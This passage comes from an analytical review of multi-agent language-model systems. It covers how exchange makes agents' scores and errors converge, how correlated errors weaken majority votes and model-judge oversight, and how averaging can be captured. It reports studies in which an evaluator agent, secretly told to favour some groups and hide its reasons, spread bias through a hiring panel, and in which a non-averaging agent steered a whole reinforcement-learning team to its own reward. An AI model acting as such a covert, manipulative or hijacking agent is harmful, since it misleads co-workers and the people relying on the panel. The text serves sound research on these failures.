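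In the next step, the agents read extracts from one another's rationales, answered again and voted, with more weight given to agents whose rationales differed most from the rest. This method got 87 of the 100 questions right, against 84 for a majority vote among five answers from one model. In a repeat of the experiment, both methods scored 85. Individual methods' scores changed by one to three points between runs, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

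The cause of any gain is also unclear. According to the abstract, sharing extracts helps more than weighting the votes. The experiment meant to separate the two gave 85 per cent with extracts and 84 without, and according to the accompanying discussion, the weighting produced the gain. But the version with extracts made the lists perpendicular before calculating the weights, so all three agents had equal weight and the vote was an ordinary majority.

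With three agents, this kind of weighting can never let a lone dissenter outvote the other two. Let dᵢⱼ be one minus the similarity of agents i and j. If agent 1 dissents, its weight is proportional to d₁₂ + d₁₃, while the combined weight of the other two is proportional to d₁₂ + d₁₃ + 2d₂₃, which is never smaller. The weights can decide the result only when all three agents give different answers.

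### Five rounds of review

To see what exchange adds, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, followed agents' scores from round to round. In each of five rounds, several worker agents assess the same piece of work in parallel. Each gives a numerical score and written reasons. An orchestrator, which is a central coordinator, combines their output into an updated state, and every worker receives it before the next round. Ganesh and colleagues ran each system ten times with different random seeds and looked for three patterns in the scores:

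- conformity, in which the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next;
- polarisation, in which their mean score moves closer to the nearer end of the scale;
- inertia, in which the mean changes by less than it did in the previous step.

Suppose four reviewers score a program 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. They give 3, 4, 4 and 5 in the next round, and 4, 4, 4 and 5 in the one after. These scores show all three patterns: the variance falls from 1.25 to 0.5 to 0.19; the mean moves toward the top of the scale, from 3.5 to 4 to 4.25; and the mean changes less each round, by 0.5 and then by 0.25.

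Ganesh and colleagues applied these measures to three tasks.

| | Code | Hiring | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 280 programming prompts designed to invite security flaws | 8,000 synthetic résumés | 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference |
| Workers | Four code reviewers | Four evaluators | Three reviewers |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Between rounds | A generator rewrites the code | Everyone receives all the scores and reasons | A meta-reviewer summarises and an author agent replies |

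In most set-ups, the variance of the scores fell by roughly half or more. The mean moved by up to half a point towards one end of the scale (polarisation), and its last change was less than about a fifth the size of its first. These trends appeared across 23 set-ups with a single model and 16 with mixed models, although polarisation was weak in hiring.

### Fewer flaws, but more of some in approved code

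In the code task, the reviewers specialised in security, efficiency, correctness and readability, and each scored how ready the program was for use. Ganesh and colleagues then checked the programs with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known types of security flaw. The rounds of review cut the overall rate of flaws by up to 50 per cent.

They looked only at programs with an average score of at least 3, which the reviewers had in effect approved. Some kinds of flaw became more common in these programs over the rounds. One lets an attacker send the program's users to a website the attacker chooses, and another lets an attacker write false entries in the program's log.

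Both results can be true at once. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain the redirection flaw in the first round, and the reviewers approve 5 of those 20. By the last round, only 16 of 100 contain it, but the reviewers approve 12 of them. Fewer programs have the flaw, but more than twice as many flawed programs would go into use. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the rise to a combination of the generator repeatedly reintroducing certain flaws and the reviewers' scores drifting upwards.

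Many of the growing flaws were the same in systems built on different models. Those systems never exchanged anything with each other, so their shared weak points must come from similarities the models already had. Within each system, the rounds of exchange made reviewers more likely to let those flaws through.

### Bias that outlasts its source

For the hiring task, a language model wrote 200 job descriptions with matching résumés. The researchers made 40 versions of each résumé that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which hinted at the candidate's gender and ethnicity. They then gave one evaluator hidden instructions to favour some groups over others for two rounds. The other evaluators' scores shifted in the same direction, and the bias remained after the researchers withdrew the instructions.

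In a further test with one model, a longer period of influence left more bias behind. Influence in early rounds also changed the final scores far more than the same influence in later rounds, when the panel's mean had almost stopped moving.

The hidden instructions told the biased agent to write with authority, to avoid words such as "perhaps" and never to reveal its reasons. The experiment therefore shows how a persuasive agent can sway a panel, but gives little evidence of how much bias would arise without one. The bias persisted after the researchers withdrew the instructions. The agents' weights never changed, so it must have survived in the text. By then the other evaluators had written biased assessments of their own, which fed into the next round.

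In peer review, the reviewers agreed more about each paper, while the average scores of different research areas moved further apart. Scores rose or fell in the same areas under every model. Ganesh and colleagues interpret this as weak preferences becoming strong ones. That is plausible, but paper quality may also differ between areas in this sample, because the researchers selected papers by the conference's decision. Comparing these scores with human reviewers' scores for each area would help separate the two explanations.

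### Better work or borrowed judgement?

Convergence can be a sign that a system is working well. If a generator fixes the problems that four reviewers point out, their scores should rise, converge and then stop changing. Some of the convergence in the code task probably reflects better code, since flaws fell sharply overall. But better code cannot explain why the reviewers approved more programs with a redirection flaw.

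The hiring task is easier to interpret because the résumé stays the same in every round. Evaluators may still have a good reason to change their scores, such as learning from a peer that a qualification is missing. The planted bias shows that bad reasons spread in the same way. It is harder to say how much of the ordinary convergence comes from peers' comments, because the three measures compare one round with the next, and agents might give steadier scores just from assessing a résumé a second time. Comparison with a panel that rescored the same résumés without seeing any comments would show how much the comments contribute.

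Ganesh and colleagues tested whether new random seeds or a mix of models would keep the agents different. Rerunning the same system with new seeds changed the details of the scores and code, but the same failures recurred. They also recurred with mixed models, though that test was limited. In the code task, one model wrote the programs and another supplied all four reviewers. In peer review, the reviewers also shared one model because the researchers assigned models by role. Only the hiring panels had a different model for each evaluator, and the planted bias still spread in those panels.

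Training the agents to differ may do more to keep them from becoming alike. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studies models whose conversations narrow in meaning over time, and reports that reinforcement learning with a reward for diversity substantially raised the measured diversity. Such a reward favours new content, whether or not it is correct.

### When the peers' answers disappear

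The main strength of *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026) is its comparison group, in which agents did not exchange views. The study used five agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with personas ranging from a gender-equality activist to a traditionalist. In each of ten rounds, every agent assigned probabilities to five labels for gender stereotyping, such as "neutral" or "stereotype reinforcing". From the fifth round on, each agent's prompt included its own earlier distribution, the average of the other agents' distributions, and an instruction to give that average about 40 per cent weight.

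Liu measured how far each agent's new distribution had shifted from its previous one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions p and q with midpoint m, this is

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

which is zero when p and q are the same. Dividing the average shift in a condition by the average shift of isolated agents gives the study's main ratio. With exchange it was 0.803, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.740 to 0.873. Without exchange it was 0.978, with an interval of 0.912 to 1.050, so those agents behaved much like the isolated ones.

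The ratio measures each agent's own shift, not the distance between agents. If the activist gave "neutral" a probability of 0.1 in every round and the traditionalist gave it 0.9, the ratio would be zero even though the two never agreed. An agent could also lower the ratio by repeating its own earlier answer, which the prompt supplied. Liu calls this self-anchoring and did not control for it, so the social effect is at most as strong as 0.803 implies. Replacing the peers' answers with unrelated text gave a ratio of 1.082, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the fall.

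A smaller set of runs gives more direct evidence because it compares agents with one another. The cosine similarity between their distributions was above 0.97 when they exchanged views and between 0.55 and 0.81 when they did not. But the prompt included an instruction to take account of the group, and the "own" distribution each agent saw was already blended with its peers' answers. The result therefore shows that the agents followed the instruction closely, but not how readily they would conform if left to decide for themselves.

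The agents did not apply the stated percentages exactly, either. When Liu raised the peers' weight from 40 to 50 per cent, the ratio fell only from 0.803 to 0.798. In the averaging models of the second section, a stronger pull always leaves less spread. A percentage in a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for the coupling strength λ.

Results for other models varied widely. Qwen3.7-Plus had a ratio of 0.391, but unrelated text also lowered its ratio, to 0.886. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a ratio of 0.034, which Liu attributes mainly to a restricted output format that led the agents to copy one another's numbers.

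With three agents instead of five, the ratio rose above 1, to 1.143 for text and 1.056 for images. Liu suggests that small groups may diversify when they communicate. Neither figure has a confidence interval, and group size also changes the length of the prompt. For text, the reported standard deviations put the gap at about three standard errors, so the effect may be real. The 1.056 for images compares agents that judged images with agents that judged text. Against a better baseline of three agents that judged images without exchange, the ratio is 0.834, which points to convergence again.

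Liu also switched the peers' answers on and off within a run, in a version with ten labels and only ten runs. The average shift was 0.046 in rounds with the peers' answers and 0.116 in rounds without them. The second figure is close to the 0.12 for agents that never communicated, and the effect did not build up over time. When the peers' answers appeared in every round, the shift fell steadily from 0.438 to 0.001. A repeat that compared the meaning of the agents' text found a much smaller difference, about 5 per cent.

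This rebound is compatible with the lasting bias in the hiring experiment because the two studies removed different things. Liu took the peers' answers out of the prompt, and the agents went back to their own views. Ganesh and colleagues removed the biased instructions but kept the text those instructions had already influenced. Together, the results suggest that anyone who wants an agent's independent view again should clear the peers' text from its input, because removing the agent that caused the problem is not enough.

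### Exchanging hidden states

Agents can also pass on hidden states instead of text. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, a method for doing this that requires no training. An agent normally turns its last hidden state into a word, which becomes its next input. In LatentMAS, it converts the hidden state directly into the next input, for up to 80 steps. As it does so, it builds up a key-value cache, the store of intermediate numbers that a language model keeps for everything it has processed. The next agent adds this cache to the front of its own and continues from there. Only the last agent writes any text.

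Across nine tests of maths, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS raised accuracy by up to 14.6 per cent and used 71 to 84 per cent fewer output tokens than agents that exchanged text. But on an easy science test, Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower with LatentMAS (98.8 per cent) than with text (99.1 per cent).

LatentMAS contains no consensus term, because nothing averages the agents' states or penalises the distance between them. Zou and colleagues prove that an agent produces the same output from its predecessor's cache as it would from the predecessor's output given directly as input, so the cache is in effect a very detailed message. Passing it on may still affect error-checking. In one arrangement, a planner hands over to a critic, then a refiner and a solver, so the critic starts with the planner's entire working and never considers the question independently first. In another,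 agents for maths, science and code work on the question before a summariser combines their results, which at least preserves three separate attempts.

*Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) says that most methods of this type pass states along a chain, so the result depends on the order of the agents. It proposes merging the caches as a set, so that order doesn't matter and duplicates count once. A set also keeps different contributions separate. For example, merging 2, 4 and 9 as a set leaves all three unchanged, whereas a consensus term would pull them towards their average, 5.

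In *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to separate what agents share from what each holds alone. Their method, ThoughtComm, joins the agents' hidden states into one list and trains a network to compress and reconstruct it. A training penalty favors compressed numbers, or "thoughts", that each affect as few parts of the hidden states as possible. A thought that affects only one agent's states counts as private, and one that affects several agents' states counts as shared. Each agent then receives the thoughts relevant to it as extra input, with weights that depend on how many agents share them.

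In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two agents advise on how to get to an airport. Both consider speed, but one recommends a car because of the luggage and the other a train because it is punctual. A simple average would blur the two reasons, while ThoughtComm is meant to keep them separate. They prove that the method can recover shared and private thoughts if the hidden states preserve all the information in those thoughts and vary enough across cases. Real language models may not meet these conditions exactly. As in LatentMAS, the training does not penalise agents for having different hidden states.

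Zheng and colleagues used three agents and two rounds of debate to compare ThoughtComm with an earlier method that finetunes the agents for debate. They reported accuracy and consensus, which they define as the share of questions on which all the agents gave the same final answer. Both were higher with ThoughtComm in eight of ten comparisons. The table shows two of those eight and the two exceptions, in per cent. MATH is a harder maths test than GSM8K.

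| Model and test | Accuracy, finetuned debate | Accuracy, ThoughtComm | Consensus, finetuned debate | Consensus, ThoughtComm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 75.8 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 39.7 | 45.6 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 69.2 | 68.4 | 80.2 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH | 72.4 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 80.7 |

Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy here. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose by 17 points while consensus hardly changed. With Llama-3-8B on MATH, the agents agreed on 74.7 per cent of questions but were right on 45.6 per cent. By the study's definition of consensus, they must have been unanimous and wrong on at least 29 per cent, the difference between the two figures. ThoughtComm was more accurate than the earlier method, but this minimum was the same for both.

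Longer debates could worsen the mismatch between consensus and accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues extended debates between two agents from two rounds to as many as six, the finetuned agents became less accurate while their consensus rose slightly. With ThoughtComm, both accuracy and consensus rose.

### Training towards the majority answer

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) make agreement the goal of training in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, whereas it is a side effect of the methods described so far. In their method, MACA, three copies of one model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. MACA then sorts the written solutions by whether they support the majority answer and trains the model to produce the supporting ones more often, without giving it the correct answers.

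This comes closer to a consensus term on outputs, but the target is a single winning answer rather than an average. The copies also share all their weights, so training makes one model's repeated answers more alike rather than bringing separate models together.

After training, all three copies of a two-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed on 43.4 per cent of GSM8K questions, up from 13.4 per cent. The accuracy of their majority answer rose from 49.6 per cent to between 54.1 and 63.1 per cent, depending on the training method. Part of the extra agreement arose because more responses contained a readable answer. Before training, 13.8 per cent of responses had none, often because they ran into a length limit. That share fell to 0.6 per cent. The gains persisted when Samanta and colleagues removed the limit.

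The figures also help separate the effects of training and exchange. The trained copies agreed on 27.2 per cent of questions before they read one another's answers and on 43.4 per cent afterwards. Looking only at the final round could therefore overstate how much agreement the debate produced.

On MATH, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts was correct rose by up to 22.4 points after training. If training had only made the model repeat its most common answer, this chance should have fallen or stayed the same, so the increase in agreement was not simply due to the model no longer exploring.

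MACA is risky on questions that the majority gets wrong. If two copies answer 9 and one correctly answers 3, training favours the reasoning that led to 9. Ketcha Kouakep and colleagues could protect a correct minority by checking each network's loss against the true label, but MACA has no such labels. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that MACA may amplify existing biases and needs a reasonably competent starting model.

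In the same study, a simpler reward for matching the majority of independent answers, with no debate, lowered the accuracy of two Llama models on GSM8K by 22.3 and 13.5 points. A training method that compares whole solutions avoided these losses even without debate, so the effect depends on how training uses the majority answer as well as on how the agents reach it. A footnote in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) similarly reports that, in preliminary tests, rewarding agents for consensus often made their conclusions less correct. The researchers therefore rewarded only accuracy and measured agreement afterwards.

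Models can also learn from one another's successes without a reward for agreement or a penalty for answering differently. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes a method that lets different models share their attempts and the rewards they earned, while each keeps its own training objective.

### A consensus term on outputs, and a missing test

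The closest match to a trained consensus term between separate language models comes from Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*. Each agent has its own preferences among possible responses to a prompt. In each round, it chooses the distribution p over responses that maximises

expected quality under p − β × KL(p‖anchor)

The anchor can be a weighted average of the current distributions of the agent's neighbours. The KL term then pulls the agent towards its neighbours, and β serves as the coupling strength λ.

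This pull leaves less diversity than the squared penalty in the second section, which preserved some spread at any finite λ. Here the anchor moves every round, and the agents' preferences add up until the group concentrates on one response, if the standard of quality stays fixed and there is a clear winner. Each agent's weight in the outcome is its influence in the network divided by its β.

In Vojnović's example, one agent has an influence of 0.25 and strongly prefers response A, with a reward of 6. Two others have a combined influence of 0.75 and mildly prefer B, with a reward of 1. If all three have the same β, A's weighted reward is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and B's is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so all three agents end up giving A. An observer would see unanimous support for a response that two of the three did not prefer. A single agent that never updates can prevent this if its influence reaches all the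 others, because every response then keeps some probability.

Vojnović tested the theory on three language models, each trained to favour a different quality in answers that people had rated. In both configurations, the group settled on the response the formula predicted. The coupling acts on the models' outputs, and their preferences have no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether coupling makes errors more alike.

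Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that penalises the distance between language-model agents' hidden states and then measures whether their errors become more correlated, though one may exist under other terms. Such a study could measure shared errors as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does, by taking all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and counting how often both chose the same wrong answer. It would also need a comparison group of uncoupled agents with the same starting weights, data and amount of training. It should report each agent's accuracy, because less accurate agents share more mistakes by chance alone.

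## Does agreement still count as evidence after synchronisation?

Agreement still counts as evidence after synchronisation, but sometimes for little more than one agent's answer. Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

so the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. All five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8 per cent, and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2 per cent. A unanimous answer is therefore right 98.6 per cent of the time. If a strong consensus term makes the agents identical without making them more accurate, both figures are 70 per cent.

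Between these extremes, suppose that all five agents share a common answer on some fraction of the questions, and that this answer is right 70 per cent of the time. On the remaining questions, they answer independently. The fraction is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. The other figures in the table are percentages.

| Error correlation | Majority is right | Agents are unanimous | Unanimous answer is right |
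|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7 | 17.1 | 98.6 |
| 0.2 | 81.0 | 33.6 | 81.6 |
| 0.5 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 74.2 |
| 0.8 | 72.7 | 83.4 | 71.2 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 100 | 70.0 |

After synchronisation, agents agree more often, but their agreement is less informative. Unanimous answers also lose accuracy much faster than majority answers do. At a correlation of 0.2, majority accuracy has fallen by less than 3 points and unanimous accuracy by 17, so someone who checks only the group's accuracy could miss most of the loss.

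Disagreement between independent agents also shows which of their answers are doubtful. When they split three to two, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a single agent. Identical agents never split, so their doubtful answers look the same as their safe ones. Even if coupling raised every agent's accuracy to 83.7 per cent while making them identical, so that the group's answers were as good as before, unanimity would no longer pick out the answers that are almost certainly right.

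### How many agents is a group worth?

For numerical estimates that the group averages, one formula gives the size of the loss. Let each of n agents have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average of k independent agents would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

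k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five agents with ρ = 0.8 are equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent agents. Adding more agents with the same ρ barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

The formula compares the group with one of its current members, and coupling may have improved those members. In the three-agent example with λ = 4, the error correlation of 0.89 gives an effective number of 1.08, but the average was as accurate as before because each agent's own error had shrunk. Each agent's state already contained most of the information from the other two, so treating the three states as separate confirmations would count the same evidence three times.

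For votes, the effective number is only a rough guide, because the accuracy of a majority depends on how often errors coincide across the whole group, which the correlation between pairs does not determine. Suppose there are two groups of five agents. The first group gives a common answer on 19 per cent of questions and answers independently on the rest, as in the table above. Agents in the second group never copy one another, but each is right 90 per cent of the time on the easy half of the questions and 50 per cent of the time on the hard half. In both groups, each agent is right 70 per cent of the time overall, the error correlation is 0.19, the effective number is 2.8, and the agents are unanimous on about 33 per cent of questions, but the two groups' votes are not equally reliable.

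| | Sometimes give a common answer | Face easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 81.1 per cent | 74.6 per cent |
| Unanimous answer is right | 82.0 per cent | 95.2 per cent |

Unanimous votes are far more reliable in the second group because they mostly occur on easy questions. To find out how reliable unanimous votes are, an engineer therefore has to count how often they were right on questions with known answers.

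### Errors that models share before any exchange

Agents may not be independent even before they are coupled, as with the security flaws that recurred in systems built on different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

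On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose among the wrong options at random. The average pair did so 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3 per cent, against 12.7 per cent for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm, matched more often than chance.

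Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracted 70 per cent of the errors and the other two 15 per cent each, two unrelated models would match 53.5 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the questions rather than the models' common origins. The cause makes little difference to someone counting votes, because five models misled by the same wrong option still provide only one piece of evidence.

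Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but models with different origins still shared some. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even in a regression that controlled for company. For two models from different companies on Helm, the regression predicts that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second good model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

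Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared the scores with human ratings of 450 of the résumé-job pairs. For two models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, the average score of five models is worth about 1.4 independent scores. The true number of independent scores may be somewhat higher, because any quirk in a human rating shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction and so raises the measured correlation.

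In a simulation with these scores, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a model chosen at random, about 20 per cent got none, roughly what five or six independent rankings would produce. Some of these rejections were correct, since some applicants suit none of the jobs. Factors other than diversity also mattered. In a simulated job market, firms hired the best-suited applicants most reliably when they used the latest model from each developer, even though these models were more alike than models chosen at random.

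### Judges that share the mistakes they are judging

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Suppose a judge model marks another model's answers to 100 questions by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 80, the other model is right on 60, and both are wrong on 15. The judge then rejects 5 correct answers. If the two models gave the same wrong answer on 5 of those 15 questions, the judge would also accept 5 incorrect answers, and the measured score would still be 60. If they gave the same wrong answer on 9, the score would rise to 64. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Helm, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

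Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour similar models when the answers are free text. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own output probabilities. Suppose there are four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.7. Chance agreement is then 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.76, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5, on a scale where independent models would score zero.

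The researchers put 8,707 questions to 39 models, once as multiple-choice questions and once as open-ended ones. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar the models were, then had nine judge models mark the open-ended answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as right 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, the smaller model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent.

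Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.84. More accurate models tend both to resemble a good judge and to deserve high scores, so Goel and colleagues also held accuracy constant. The correlation then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Excluding a judge's own answers is therefore not enough to make a comparison impartial. The evidence is correlational, and Goel and colleagues say that proving similarity raises scores would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

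They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Both studies date from 2025 and tested models that developers have since replaced, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

Differences between models can be useful in training as well as in checking. Goel and colleagues had four small models label data for three larger ones on 15 language tasks. On average, the larger models started at 75.1 per cent accuracy, 4.1 points below the small models, but gained 7.4 points from training on these labels. The gains were larger on tasks where the small and large models' mistakes had been less alike. Allowing for the gap in accuracy weakened the correlation between similarity and gain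 from −0.85 to −0.35.

### When exchange narrows estimates, and when it improves them

Researchers can compare people's answers before and after an exchange with those of a group that never exchanged anything. Lorenz and colleagues did this with 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of 12. The students estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border, five times each. For two questions they saw the average of the group's previous estimates, for two they saw everyone's estimates, and for two they saw only their own last answer. The students earned money for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to conform.

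In the student experiment described in the second section, estimates converged and confidence grew, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. Where students saw others' estimates, the truth lay about one place further from the middle of their twelve ranked answers. When students saw only their own answers, diversity and error hardly changed, so answering again does not explain the convergence. The hiring panels of language models had no such comparison.

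The group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the particular questions asked. A few people guessed far too high. For the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, the average first estimate was 838, the median was 170 and the true figure was 198. Because the typical estimate was a little low, seeing the much higher average led people to raise their estimates towards the truth. With other questions, the same feedback could move a group's estimates away from the truth.

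*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) challenges the view that a group must stay independent or diverse to be accurate. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control condition, and compared their estimates before and after social influence. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food, according to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* Social influence improved the group's estimates in decentralised networks and made them worse in centralised ones.

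Repeated averaging can produce such an improvement if the more accurate members move less towards the group average. Suppose agents hold 2, 4 and 9, the truth is 3, and at each step every agent replaces a fixed fraction of its value with the group average. An agent's influence on the final value is inversely proportional to that fraction. If the first two agents replace 20 per cent and the third replaces 50 per cent, their influences are in the ratio 5 to 5 to 2, and the group moves from an average of 5 to a consensus of 4. If the first two replace 50 per cent and the third 20 per cent, the consensus is about 6.3.

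The two experiments do not flatly contradict each other, since one found no significant improvement in groups where everyone saw the same information, and the other found an improvement in decentralised networks with different questions. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, names centralisation as the key network property for the accuracy of crowds. But nobody held a central position among the Zurich students, so centralisation cannot be the whole explanation. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, conclude from theory, simulations and data from 2,885 people in four earlier experiments that the effect of centralisation depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already argued from a mathematical model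 that whether influence helps depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy.

Even when exchange improves the group's estimate, the members' final answers do not separately confirm it. In the example, the consensus of 4 is better than the original average of 5, but three agents all holding 4 provide no more evidence than one does.

### When no one keeps outsized influence

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) gives an exact condition for repeated averaging to lead very large groups to the truth. Each agent starts with the truth plus independent, zero-mean noise, and the group then follows DeGroot's rule. As the group grows, all opinions converge to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero.

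This is because the variance of the consensus is proportional to the sum of the squares of the influence weights from the second section, s₁ to sₙ. The weights sum to one, so the sum of their squares is never larger than the largest weight. If the largest weight shrinks to zero as the group grows, the noise in the consensus disappears too. If one agent keeps a third of the influence however large the group becomes, at least a ninth of its noise variance remains in the consensus.

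When links run both ways and agents weight everyone they listen to equally, Golub and Jackson show that an agent's influence is proportional to its number of links. In a ring of 100 agents, each has an influence of 1/100. In a star of the same size, everyone listens to themselves and a hub, and the hub listens to everyone. The hub has 100 of the 298 links, counting each agent's link to itself, and so has just over a third of the influence. The star's consensus is worth about 8.5 independent estimates, and adding agents can never raise this above nine. A small group also keeps too much influence if everyone gives it some weight, even indirectly.

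Golub and Jackson note that how quickly agents reach consensus is unrelated to whether the consensus is true. Its accuracy does depend on who has information at the start. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to groups in which some members begin with no opinion. An informed agent's weight in the consensus then depends on how many agents are closer to it in the network than to any other informed agent, and on how well connected those agents are. The consensus may reflect only a fraction of the available information, even in networks that satisfy Golub and Jackson's condition.

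Golub and Jackson assume independent noise, so their condition gives no protection against shared errors. If the initial errors have correlation ρ, the effective number of agents becomes

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ) × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²))

With equal weights, this is the formula from earlier in this section. At ρ = 0.8, a very large star is worth 1.22 independent agents and a very large ring 1.25, so replacing the star with a ring hardly helps. Spreading influence evenly helps when agents have learned different things, but it cannot correct a mistake they all learned.

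### Agreement on value estimates

In some reinforcement-learning teams, agents must agree on an estimate before they can act for the common good. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta study a method of this kind that Kaiqing Zhang and co-workers introduced in 2018. All agents see the same situation and one another's actions, but each sees only its own reward. The agents try to maximise the team's average reward, which none of them can observe.

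Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic learns from the gap between what it predicted and what happened. In situation s, followed by reward rᵢ and situation s′, agent i's gap is

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

where Vᵢ is the critic's estimate and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count less. The agent adjusts its critic's weights to reduce the gap, sends them to its neighbours, and replaces its own with a weighted average of those it receives. It treats a second model, which predicts the team's average reward, in the same way. The actor then learns from these shared estimates instead of from the agent's private reward.

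Suppose five agents would receive 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from a joint action. Each agent's own experience pulls its reward model towards its own figure, while equal averaging pulls all five models towards the team average of 4. Agreement is useful here because it carries information that no agent had alone. The actors are not averaged, so the agents can still act differently. But when the five critics give the same value, they are giving one pooled estimate, so their agreement doesn't count as five independent assessments.

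This pooling has the most extreme form of the weakness that Golub and Jackson's condition describes. Under pure averaging, a single agent that never updates has all the influence if its value reaches everyone. Suppose four agents start at 0 and a fifth stays at 10. If the four repeatedly average all five values equally, they move to 2, then 3.6, and reach 8.9 after ten steps. They converge to 10 whatever their starting values.

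Figura and colleagues prove that learning does not prevent this. One agent in their model keeps learning from its own reward and sending out its weights, but skips the averaging step. All the other critics converge to that agent's estimates, so the whole team maximises one member's reward. In the second section, private targets kept agents from conforming completely. Here the learning steps shrink towards zero during training while the averaging continues at full strength, so each agent's own experience has less and less influence.

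The proof covers critics that are linear functions of fixed features. Figura and colleagues also ran a small simulation with neural networks, in which five agents on a six-by-six grid each had to reach a particular square. After 200 rounds of training, all five reached their squares when every agent averaged, but when one did not, only that agent reached its square in the run they show. The reward estimates converged in both cases, although more slowly in the second, so convergence alone would not have revealed the problem. Figura and colleagues designed the agent as an attacker, but a faulty agent that could send estimates but not receive them would have the same effect. Averaging rules that resist extreme or persistently different values offer some protection, but they may ignore a lone agent that is right.

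## When do agents coordinate without a central coordinator?

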